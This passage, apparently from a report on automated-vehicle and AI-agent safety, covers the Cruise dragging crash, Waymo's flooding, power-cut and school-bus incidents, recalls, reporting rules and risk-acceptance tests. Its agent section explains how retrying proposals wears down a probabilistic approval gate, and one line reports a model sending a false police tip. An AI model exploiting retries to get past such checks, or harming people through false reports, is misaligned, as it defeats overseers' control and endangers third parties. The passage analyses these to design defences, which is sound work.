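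Waymo cars encountered flooding again on 20 May, when a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood advisory. Several cars got stuck. The Next Web reports that Waymo paused service in five cities. The company told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that official alerts were only one of its sources of weather information. It didn't answer a question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

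An AJC journalist was in a Waymo that got stuck three times on one trip. It first tried to pull over for safety, into a flooded church car park, and a Waymo employee had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It then stopped under a bridge, in the lane with the deeper water. Although this is one passenger's account, the first event shows how a fallback, in this case pulling over, can take a car into the hazard. A car that can't assess the road ahead may be no better at assessing the place where it plans to stop.

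### A pullover based on the wrong picture

The same weakness had much worse consequences in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

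Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from an investigation report that Cruise had commissioned. Times in the table are in seconds from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian meet, but it doesn't consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
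| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking now would avoid her completely |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software wrongly records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect and see the car already moving |
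| 5.8 | Wheel slip, caused by her legs, triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for the last time |

The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state an automated vehicle aims for when it can't continue. Koopman notes that, despite the name, this state isn't guaranteed to have the lowest possible risk. Moving out of the traffic lane may well reduce risk after a minor side impact, but almost any movement increases it when a person is under the car. The software had recorded the wrong situation, and the fallback worked as its designers intended for that situation.

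Better sensors alone might not have helped. The lidars had a poor view of the area close to the car, but a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs without classifying or tracking them. It had also tracked her for more than half a minute, then lost her just before the impact. Koopman argues that the car shouldn't have moved until it had accounted for everyone who had been nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it.

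Koopman also recommends a short wait for remote assistance after a collision. The Cruise car stood still for a twentieth of a second, while its remote assistants needed up to five seconds to connect. They could see and hear that the car had hit someone, so even a 30-second wait would probably have prevented the dragging. Collisions are rare enough that such a wait would add very little to congestion. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured quick movement because the public had criticised its cars for blocking streets. A car on a railway crossing would still need an exception, but the exception should require positive evidence that staying is more dangerous than moving.

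A proof in Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, explains why some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable. Suppose a side impact and a run-over look identical to the car. A rule that lets it pull over after 90% of side impacts then also lets it pull over after 90% of run-overs. In general, for two situations that require different decisions,

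α + β ≥ 1 − δ,

where α is the chance of approving an unsafe action, β is the chance of blocking a useful one, and δ measures how well the observations distinguish the situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If δ is 0.6 and the rule blocks only 10% of useful movements, it must approve at least 30% of dangerous ones. The designers can accept more unnecessary stops or obtain better information. The camera pictures suggest that Cruise's car had useful information which its software didn't use.

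By contrast, a Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph and stopped in its lane, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child, who had minor injuries, had walked to the kerb after the collision, which made this case easier. But Waymo's cars have also moved too soon. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes one that hit a metal barrier eight months after the Cruise crash. It tried to pull over with the barrier hooked to it and scraped five parked vehicles before it stopped.

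### Thousands of dark signals and a limited number of helpers

Asking a person can look like the safest response after the Cruise crash, but it is limited by how many requests people can answer promptly. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent more requests about dark traffic signals than its remote assistants could promptly answer.

Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Some signals were dark from noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride service 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops. The total includes stops for other reasons, such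 as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

The remaining stops still disrupted emergency services. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The same overload affected city staff who tried to reach the company. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line and that one person was on hold for 53 minutes.

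An invented fleet shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. The fleet makes 200 requests an hour, which is 200 minutes of work:

1,000 × (1/5) × (1/60) = 3.3 helpers.

A careful company might employ ten. If the cars ask independently of one another, only about one request in 400 then has to wait for a free helper. Now a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour:

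1,000 × 6 × (1/60) = 100 helpers.

The ten helpers can answer only 600 requests an hour. If each car drives for ten minutes between requests, it will eventually wait 90 minutes for each answer, and about 900 of the 1,000 cars will be standing still at any moment. This happens even though the cars drive no worse than they did the day before and each request is reasonable.

When cars need help for unrelated reasons, a company can plan for the demand because the ups and downs of many cars largely cancel out. In ordinary conditions, the invented fleet's 200 requests an hour would typically vary by only about 14 in either direction, so a threefold reserve looks generous. A shared cause, such as a power cut, raises the rate for every car at once, so the increases don't cancel out. Adding more cars makes ordinary demand more predictable, which may encourage the company to keep a smaller reserve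 for each car, but it doesn't protect against a power cut.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If all 829 cars in the affected area had been on the road together, each making a hypothetical six one-minute requests an hour, they would have occupied 83 assistants. Waymo doesn't publish the real rate, which may have been much lower.

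Koopman told Fortune that the jams looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That distinction is a good reason to examine the hour in which Waymo kept the service running. In the invented fleet, the queue would pass 50 requests within a minute of the change. A company could set a rule to stop new trips at that point and send idle cars to park while the streets are still clear. Waymo says it now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and can tell its cars when a region has lost power, so that they ask less often.

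These changes should help in the next power cut, but they address a cause that Waymo now knows about. Thick smoke, an earthquake or a failed mobile network could also make every car uncertain at once. The car therefore needs a safe response when it gets no answer. At a dark signal, it could wait 30 seconds and then proceed as a human driver would at a four-way stop, or turn right and park. The car must have some confidence in what it can see to do either, but waiting indefinitely in a junction is also risky.

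In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. On the usual scale of driving automation, a level 4 system must handle its own fallback, while a level 3 system may rely on a person. Smith says a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He also observed that some Waymos were blocking others. Answering the cars' requests in the order they arrive can then waste effort, because a car may get permission to move while another stationary car is in its way. Someone has to decide which car to release first, which requires a view of the whole street.

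### How well people take over

Even with enough people available, their answers may be late or wrong. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives average one-way delays between car and assistant of 100 to 300 milliseconds. The companies that gave a worst case reported delays of up to 500 milliseconds. Research cited in the report suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

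Most remote assistants don't drive, though. They answer questions or suggest a route, and the car's software still controls the steering and brakes. Tesla is an exception, since its assistants can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Network delay is a good reason not to rely on remote help while a car is moving, but it hardly matters once the car has stopped in a safe place. If the network adds a quarter of a second in each direction, an assistant who spends 20 seconds studying the picture adds 40 times as much delay.

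A vehicle that asks a remote assistant for help depends on that person's judgement. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB reports that the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the scene may have been confusing, but the car had stopped correctly before the assistant overruled it.

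The Austin case is evidence against relying on cars to ignore dangerous advice, as all seven companies had assured Senator Markey they would. A car requests help when its software is uncertain, so the software is poorly placed to detect a wrong answer. Markey's report also criticises Waymo for using assistants in the Philippines who don't need a US driving licence. That may be a weakness, but it doesn't explain this mistake, because the assistant was in Michigan. A more direct remedy would be to let a single assistant tell the car to keep waiting, but require a second to agree before the car passes a possible school bus.

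People who are already at the controls can also struggle when automation hands over suddenly. Bauranov recounts the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice made the speed sensors malfunction, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mistakenly held the aircraft in a stall. They were professionals, but the system gave them control when its information was least reliable. A remote assistant knows less about what has just happened and has a narrower view. In the Cruise crash, assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging someone and they saw only a slightly delayed picture.

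These cases all support having the machine reach a state in which it can wait before it asks a person for help, though they don't establish an average time for people to take over. If the machine can't reach that state by itself, a remote person is unlikely to rescue it. When it asks for help, it should show the person the moments before the stop as well as the current view, so that they can see how the situation arose.

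### Pausing an AI agent

An AI agent can often reach a safe state immediately. If a refund agent encounters an unfamiliar payment page, it can stop for an hour and only delay one customer. Stopping doesn't expose it to oncoming traffic, as it can for a vehicle, and the page usually stays the same while the agent waits. Asking a person is therefore a much better default for agents than for vehicles.

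A pause may leave a task half done. Suppose a customer asks an agent to change a flight. The agent cancels the old booking, then finds that the airline has redesigned its booking page. If the agent pauses there, the customer has no flight and the price may rise in the meantime, whereas a pause before the cancellation would have been harmless.

The operator can reduce this problem by ordering the steps carefully. The agent should do everything that might fail, such as finding the new flight and checking the price, before it does anything it can't undo. If the airline allows it, the agent should reserve the new seat first and cancel the old one last. Databases offer a stronger solution called a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. A company can use transactions within its own database, but usually not across an airline, a bank and a hotel, because no single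 program controls all three.

For those tasks, the operator can prepare a way to undo each completed step, such as cancelling the hotel if the flight booking fails. Some reversals cost money, and some, such as recalling an email, don't work. The agent also needs a record of what it has finished, kept outside its own memory. If a refund goes through but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, an agent without such a record may issue the refund again when it resumes. A unique number for each payment lets the bank recognise and refuse a duplicate request.

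An operator can also use a version of Simplex. In *GURU*, learned agents make proposals, a rules engine checks them, and conventional software that engineers have validated is the trusted fallback. This works well when a program can verify the result exactly. For example, an untested program can sort a list, and a slower but proven program can redo the work if a check finds the list out of order. But many of an agent's mistakes concern meaning, and no exact check exists for those. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that examines an agent's proposed change to a company's cloud systems before the change takes effect. According to the paper, the gate's judgement of whether the change makes sense is still probabilistic.

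Such a gate becomes less reliable if the agent can keep trying. Suppose the gate wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals. If an agent submits ten different unsafe proposals and carries out the first one that passes, Wan and colleagues calculate that the chance of an unsafe action is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If a gate that checks an agent's proposed actions wrongly approves 5% of unsafe proposals, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 50 unsafe proposals has a 92% chance of getting at least one approved. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because many agents routinely retry after a refusal. The operator can limit the number of retries, or have the gate produce a complete list of acceptable actions before it receives any proposal. With a fixed list, extra proposals don't increase the risk, which depends only on whether the list contains an unsafe action.

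A single cause can trigger many requests for help at once and overload the people who assist agents, as happened to Waymo's assistants. If the payment provider redesigns its page overnight, a monitor that normally flags about a hundred of a shop's 5,000 daily refund requests may flag them all. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take almost 42 hours. The refunds can safely wait while the shop finds more staff, or checks the new page once and updates the agent. But the employee reviewing them may be tempted to clear the queue by approving everything, which would make a fraudulent request much more likely to get through than on an ordinary day.

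## Learning from operation and checking the repairs

When a hurried employee approves a fraudulent refund, the shop can look up afterwards what the agent proposed, whether the monitor flagged it and how long the employee spent on it. The operator of a robot, a vehicle or an agent can use records like these in a cycle that repeats for as long as the system is in service:

1. Record near misses as well as harm.
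2. Restrict operation so that the system avoids the condition for now.
3. Find the assumption that failed.
4. Repair the system.
5. Test the repair, including in conditions that differ from those of the original incident.
6. Widen the permitted conditions again in stages.

Near misses are worth recording because they are much more common than injuries and often have the same causes. If one in 500 illegal passes of a stopped school bus injured a child, a company that investigated only injuries would miss, on average, 499 warnings before the first injury. A near miss might also be a household robot making an emergency stop with a child within reach, or an employee rejecting a refund agent's wrong payment. Records are harder to collect in a home than on a road because the evidence is often video of the owner's family, which the owner may reasonably refuse to share.

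Operators restrict a system early in the cycle because diagnosis takes time. After the flood in San Antonio, for example, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions the same day, before it had decided on a recall.

### A safety performance indicator for school buses

A company can also look for failed assumptions before they cause an incident. Under UL 4600, a voluntary American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, the company writes a safety case and attaches safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if it crosses that threshold, the claim no longer holds. The company then has to correct the product or the argument in its safety case, even if nobody has been harmed.

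Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters. The indicator is the number of violations each week. With 3,000 encounters a week, a fleet exactly at the claimed limit would average three violations. Eight is a reasonable threshold because that fleet would have eight or more in only about 1.2% of weeks. If a software update raised the rate to one in 200, the fleet would average 15 violations a week and have a 98% chance of reaching the threshold in the first week. Its overall crash rate might not change that week.

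The indicator counts only the violations that someone detects. If the company relies on the car's own software to identify school buses, a car that fails to recognise a bus will record neither an encounter nor a violation. The company therefore needs evidence from outside the car, which in Austin, Texas, came from cameras on the school buses. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had documented no violations, which could mean that the cars behaved better there or that fewer cameras were recording.

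### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's recall filings on freeway construction zones describe two rounds of repair. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones listed on the road authorities' schedules, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's field safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including better awareness of and response to freeway closures.

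On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction in a different way, by driving between the cones that marked off a closed lane next to them. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June the company's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways without a human driver.

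Waymo seems to have designed the Phoenix changes for closures that it could learn of beforehand and that a car would enter by a ramp. A better list of planned closures helps in those cases, but it doesn't make a car recognise cones or stop it from steering through them to avoid something else. The filing describes the changes only briefly, so they may have been broader.

The June repair addressed both causes of the Bay Area events. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered one. The company began installing the update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished installing it on 29 June. The filing doesn't include the number of closures that the repaired cars had handled correctly by then, so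 outsiders can't judge whether the evidence justified the return.

Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Rivers reports that after the incidents near Burlingame in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

The official follow-up to the June recall could not have revealed this. NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), calls for eight quarterly status reports and then three annual ones. Such reports count repaired vehicles. Waymo had updated every car by the end of June, so its reports could show a complete recall while the cars were again driving into construction zones.

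### Stopped school buses

Waymo's school-bus fault began with a software update. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says its cars already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

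Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October because of a news report about a car in Atlanta (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). That car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near students getting off. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

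Waymo decided on a correction on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. The recall it filed on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The Austin school district had counted more, and its lawyers listed 19 violations since the start of the school year in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November. Five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to assure it that the updates were in place. In one of the five, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that were still waiting for the updates, but that can't explain a violation on 1 December. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo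 after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district's police chief saying that the bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed.

The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November, Topka asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The police chief said that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). According to Axios, the company believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses.

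Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that Waymo should have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain until it had proved that the repair worked. He suggests several ways to do that without halting service entirely. For example, Waymo could have avoided scheduled stops at the times when buses use them, and the district already had an app that tracked its buses. Waymo could also have treated every stopped school bus as if children were boarding, or put safety drivers in the cars.

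Waymo's refusal to accept a full halt is easier to defend than refusing these narrower measures would be. A halt of more than eight hours a day would have moved many passengers into cars with human drivers, who have more serious crashes. Waiting behind a parked bus delays a passenger by only a few minutes. Waiting would also have helped when the car recognised the bus but misread its signals.

Koopman also doubts Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers. Austin had recorded 24 violations by a fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars. He estimates that about 1% of the city's human drivers had received such a ticket. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped buses, but neither the company nor the district has published those figures.

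His comparison of repeat offences is more persuasive. About 98% of drivers who received a school-bus ticket in Austin that semester didn't receive another. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo had received 25 tickets by early March 2026 and had paid each one on time. The violations may have involved different cars, but all the cars ran software from the same company, and only that company can correct it.

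### Why incidents continued after the repair

The repair may have been based on the assumption that the school-bus incidents had a single cause. The filing explains why a car that was stopped or stopping for a bus would drive on too early. But an Austin school official told School Transportation News that some cars hadn't stopped at all, and Koopman says the same of many of the videos. Correcting the software's judgement about blocking the bus wouldn't help a car that never began to yield.

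People can also cause violations that a software repair doesn't address. On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant caused one by giving a stopped Waymo in Austin the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) mentions another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Waymo had spent part of December collecting data on the district's buses, including their light patterns. Another violation followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

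On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. The query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the repair failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

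The repair may have helped even though most incidents came after it. Suppose a fleet had 20 violations in the nine weeks before a repair and 25 in the 18 school weeks after it. Most of the violations came afterwards, but the weekly rate fell by more than a third. Publicity can also make people report incidents they would previously have ignored.

Austin's public record doesn't show the pattern that NHTSA found. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November 2025 and had issued only 25 tickets by the following March, so most of the Austin violations came before or during the repair. NHTSA must be counting a different set of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the total and the number reported by Waymo confidential. Waymo's records may contain many violations that never led to a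 ticket, but outsiders can't check this.

### How much evidence a repair needs

The failure-free formula used for deaths per mile can also be used to check a repair. To claim with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation, and it must check every one. If it finds one violation, it needs about 4,700 encounters in total. Waymo told TechCrunch that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (*Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior*), so the whole fleet could collect this evidence in a week or two. Collecting it in a city with 100 encounters a week would take 30 school weeks.

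All 3,000 encounters also need to involve the repaired software and cover a realistic mix of conditions. A thousand encounters with one type of bus in daylight provide little evidence of how the software handles another type at dusk. If the company tests the repair in a simulator first, it should include encounters that differ from the recorded violations, because engineers may have adjusted the software until it passed those specific cases.

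A company can do a rougher check with only the number of violations per week. The average in the Austin district's letter is 1.5 a week. If that rate had not changed after the repair, there would still be a 22% chance of a week with no violations and a 5% chance of two such weeks in a row, so two weeks without violations are modest evidence that the rate has fallen. The company would need 20 weeks without violations to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen by at least 90%, to 0.15 a week or less.

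Waymo's record without citations in Austin runs from the end of March to early November, roughly 20 school weeks. If the cameras and the ticketing worked as before, and the cars met about as many buses, this is good evidence of a large improvement there. However, the count starts after the last known violation instead of at the November 2025 repair. That is reasonable if Waymo changed the software again in the spring, but otherwise it leaves out the violations that followed the repair, which matter most. The record is also weak evidence about cities where nobody records violations.

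### Updates that remove an existing ability

Waymo's fleet passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025. The next month's release removed part of an ability the earlier software had, so those miles were poor evidence of how the new software would behave around school buses. A company has to check that an update fixes the intended problem and that everything else still works.

Engineers usually use regression testing, running the new version on old cases and looking for any that have become worse. Finding a rare fault this way takes many examples of each situation. If an update makes a car drive past one stopped bus in 200, and the test set contains 50 varied bus encounters, there is a 78% chance that the fault will not appear in any of them.

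The company can then release the update to a few cars first. If it updates 5% of the fleet, those cars would have about 150 of the 3,000 weekly encounters. At a rate of one violation per 200 encounters, there is a 47% chance that none occurs in the first week. A small first release exposes fewer children to a fault, but the company learns more slowly. The time between stages should therefore depend on the number of relevant encounters rather than a fixed schedule. On a fixed schedule, an update released in July, when schools are closed, could reach the entire fleet before any car had met a school bus.

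Reinstalling the previous version is often the fastest correction. It also brings back any defects the update had fixed, so the company has to decide which set of faults is worse.

The operator of an AI agent can run regression tests more easily, by giving the new version thousands of stored requests and comparing its proposals with the old version's. But the agent's behaviour can change even if the operator changes nothing, because another company usually supplies the underlying model and may update it. If the supplier lets customers stay on a fixed version, a shop can test a new one before switching. The shop should also rerun the tests when a payment provider or website changes. Old cases are harder to replay for robots, because a simulator has to reproduce how the new version's different movements would have affected the objects around the robot.

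### Duties to monitor and report

Companies do much of this work voluntarily. Four sets of rules require monitoring or reporting, or set terms for changes, and they differ in what they cover.

| Rules | What they provide | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles report crashes, the serious ones within five days | In force since 2021; revised in June 2025 |
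| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Makers monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences, including some without a crash | Adopted in June 2026; due to take effect in early 2027 |
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | Providers of high-risk systems collect performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
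| US change plans for medical devices | Makers can agree future software changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance | In law since December 2022; final guidance in December 2024 |

The American order covers only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases, so the order didn't require it to report them. NHTSA's opening file from October 2025 lists one incident reported by the media and none by the manufacturer. Recall law also requires a company to notify the agency once it determines that its product has a safety defect, but the company has some control over when it makes that determination. On 30 October Waymo decided to correct the software, and on 2 December it decided on a recall.

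States can fill part of this gap. In California, since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman proposes going further, with something like the penalty points on a human driver's licence. A company with enough points would have to stop operating or exclude the situation from its domain.

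The UN regulation is better suited to unforeseen conditions because it also covers occurrences that hurt nobody. It applies through a system in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and the United States doesn't belong to it. The United States can adopt a parallel set of UN rules, but they have no effect there until it writes them into its own law.

The EU AI Act requires monitoring of the whole system in use, which should include its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. Its reporting duty covers only serious incidents, which generally means death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Self-driving cars mostly fall under separate EU vehicle law.

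Under the FDA's change plans, a medical-device maker describes in advance the changes it intends to make, the tests each must pass, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application. A similar plan for a robotaxi might allow updates to the prediction software only if the car still stayed stopped in several thousand varied school-bus encounters. This would probably have caught the August 2025 fault, but only if someone had thought to include school buses in the plan. Separately, American medical-device makers must report any malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, which includes some near misses.

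In the United States, an ordinary warehouse robot, household robot or refund agent falls under none of the four sets of rules. The EU AI Act will cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that handles a shop's refunds, and how it treats a robot depends partly on whether the AI performs a safety function. Other laws cover some of the remaining cases. For example, American makers of consumer products must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and employers must report work-related deaths and hospital admissions. Neither duty would cover an agent that sends money to the wrong people.

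A reporting duty also can't help until someone notices the event. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. A shop can address both problems in its contract with the agent's supplier by requiring access to complete logs, notice before the model changes, and prompt warning of failures at other customers.

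## Deciding whether the remaining risk may be accepted

Some risk remains after all the limits, alarms and repairs, and someone has to decide whether the system may operate anyway. Engineers generally define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), so anyone who calls a system safe has judged its remaining risk acceptable. A regulation that treated safety as the absence of all risk could keep automated vehicles off the road.

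### Who decides today

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the company is usually the first to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Waymo, an internal safety board makes decisions such as whether to recall software. States can add conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Countries that apply the UN vehicle rules require a government authority to approve a vehicle type before sale. The European Union requires machinery manufacturers to assess the risk, and an outside certifier also checks some of the more hazardous products. A shop manager who starts using an AI agent to handle refunds usually decides alone, often without any stated criterion.

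Engineers make many smaller decisions of this kind before a product reaches a board. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a method in which a team works to a numerical limit on total risk. For a rare hazardous situation, the team assumes that the vehicle behaves dangerously every time the situation occurs. If the resulting risk is a small fraction of the limit, the team can accept it without adding a safeguard. Otherwise, the team adds one or changes the product.

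Suppose the limit is one serious injury in 10 million hours, and a situation that would always cause one arises once in a billion hours. The team can accept this risk because it uses only 1% of the limit. But 50 such risks would use half the limit, and hazards nobody listed use an unknown part of the rest. The team therefore needs to keep a running total of the risks it accepts and leave a generous reserve for the unlisted hazards.

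### Three tests applied to one shuttle service

There is no universally accepted test for the total. Three are in common use:

- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** The maker keeps adding protective measures until the next one would cost far more than the harm it prevents. British safety law uses this test.
- **No worse than the system replaced.** Engineers call this GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives a stricter version, in which the new system has to be safer than the old one.
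- **Positive risk balance.** The system has to do less harm than people doing the same task. Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*, link its use for automated driving to a German ethics commission that reported in 2017.

Suppose a town plans to replace its buses with driverless shuttles. For every 10 million miles, its bus drivers have 4 crashes with a serious injury, ordinary car drivers on the same streets have 10, and the shuttles are expected to have 6. An extra side sensor would prevent one of those 6 crashes for $300,000, and an attendant on every shuttle would prevent two more for $40 million. The town values preventing a serious crash at $1 million.

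| Version | Serious crashes per 10 million miles | ALARP | No worse than the buses (4) | Better than car drivers (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 6 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| With the sensor | 5 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| With the sensor and attendants | 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

None of the tests is always the strictest. The shuttle as built fails ALARP because it lacks the sensor, which costs less than the crash it would prevent. Attendants would cost $20 million for each crash prevented, so ALARP doesn't require them, but without them the shuttle is more dangerous than the buses. If the shuttles were replacing private cars instead, the version without the sensor would be safer than the cars but would still fail ALARP.

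The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of test. If an average bus carries 12 people and an average shuttle carries 4, the shuttles have to drive 30 million miles to replace 10 million bus miles. Shuttles with the sensor would have 15 serious crashes over that distance, while the buses had 4. If the same passengers drove themselves, with 1.5 people in each car, they would have about 80 serious crashes. Whether the shuttles make the town safer therefore depends on how people would otherwise travel.

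The town also doesn't know these rates exactly. A shuttle with a true rate of 5 serious crashes per 10 million miles has a 44% chance of 4 or fewer in its first 10 million, so it could appear to match the buses.

To apply ALARP, engineers need to name a safety measure and estimate how much harm it prevents, which they can't do well for a condition nobody has thought of. Comparisons with buses or human drivers include harm from every cause, but only after it has happened. It therefore makes sense to use ALARP together with one of these comparisons.

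Comparing a system's risk with human performance works well for a refund agent, because a shop can measure how often its staff pay the wrong customer. The comparison is difficult for household robots, since hardly anyone records how often people are injured per hour of chores such as washing up.

### The case for a system that is better on average

Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths a year on a region's roads, and automated cars available now would cause 80. If the region waits five years for better cars, 100 more people will die than if it had switched to the current ones. Nobody can identify those people, so a regulator who delays a release attracts less blame than one who approves a car that later kills someone. That is a good reason to calculate how many deaths a delay would cause.

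Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) against waiting until self-driving cars are nearly perfect before releasing them. Koopman and Michael Wagner, in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that this work assumed the cars' safety was perfectly known at release. If a region's self-driving cars are equally likely to cause 20 fewer deaths a year or 20 more, the expected number of lives saved is zero. The argument against waiting is therefore much stronger for Waymo, which already has a long record of few serious crashes, than for a company with a new system.

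Automated cars would save the estimated 100 lives if they could replace every human driver at once. A fleet that does 1% of the driving would save about one life in five years, so most of the benefit of a small early release comes from what the company learns.

### Risk to particular groups, consent and careless driving

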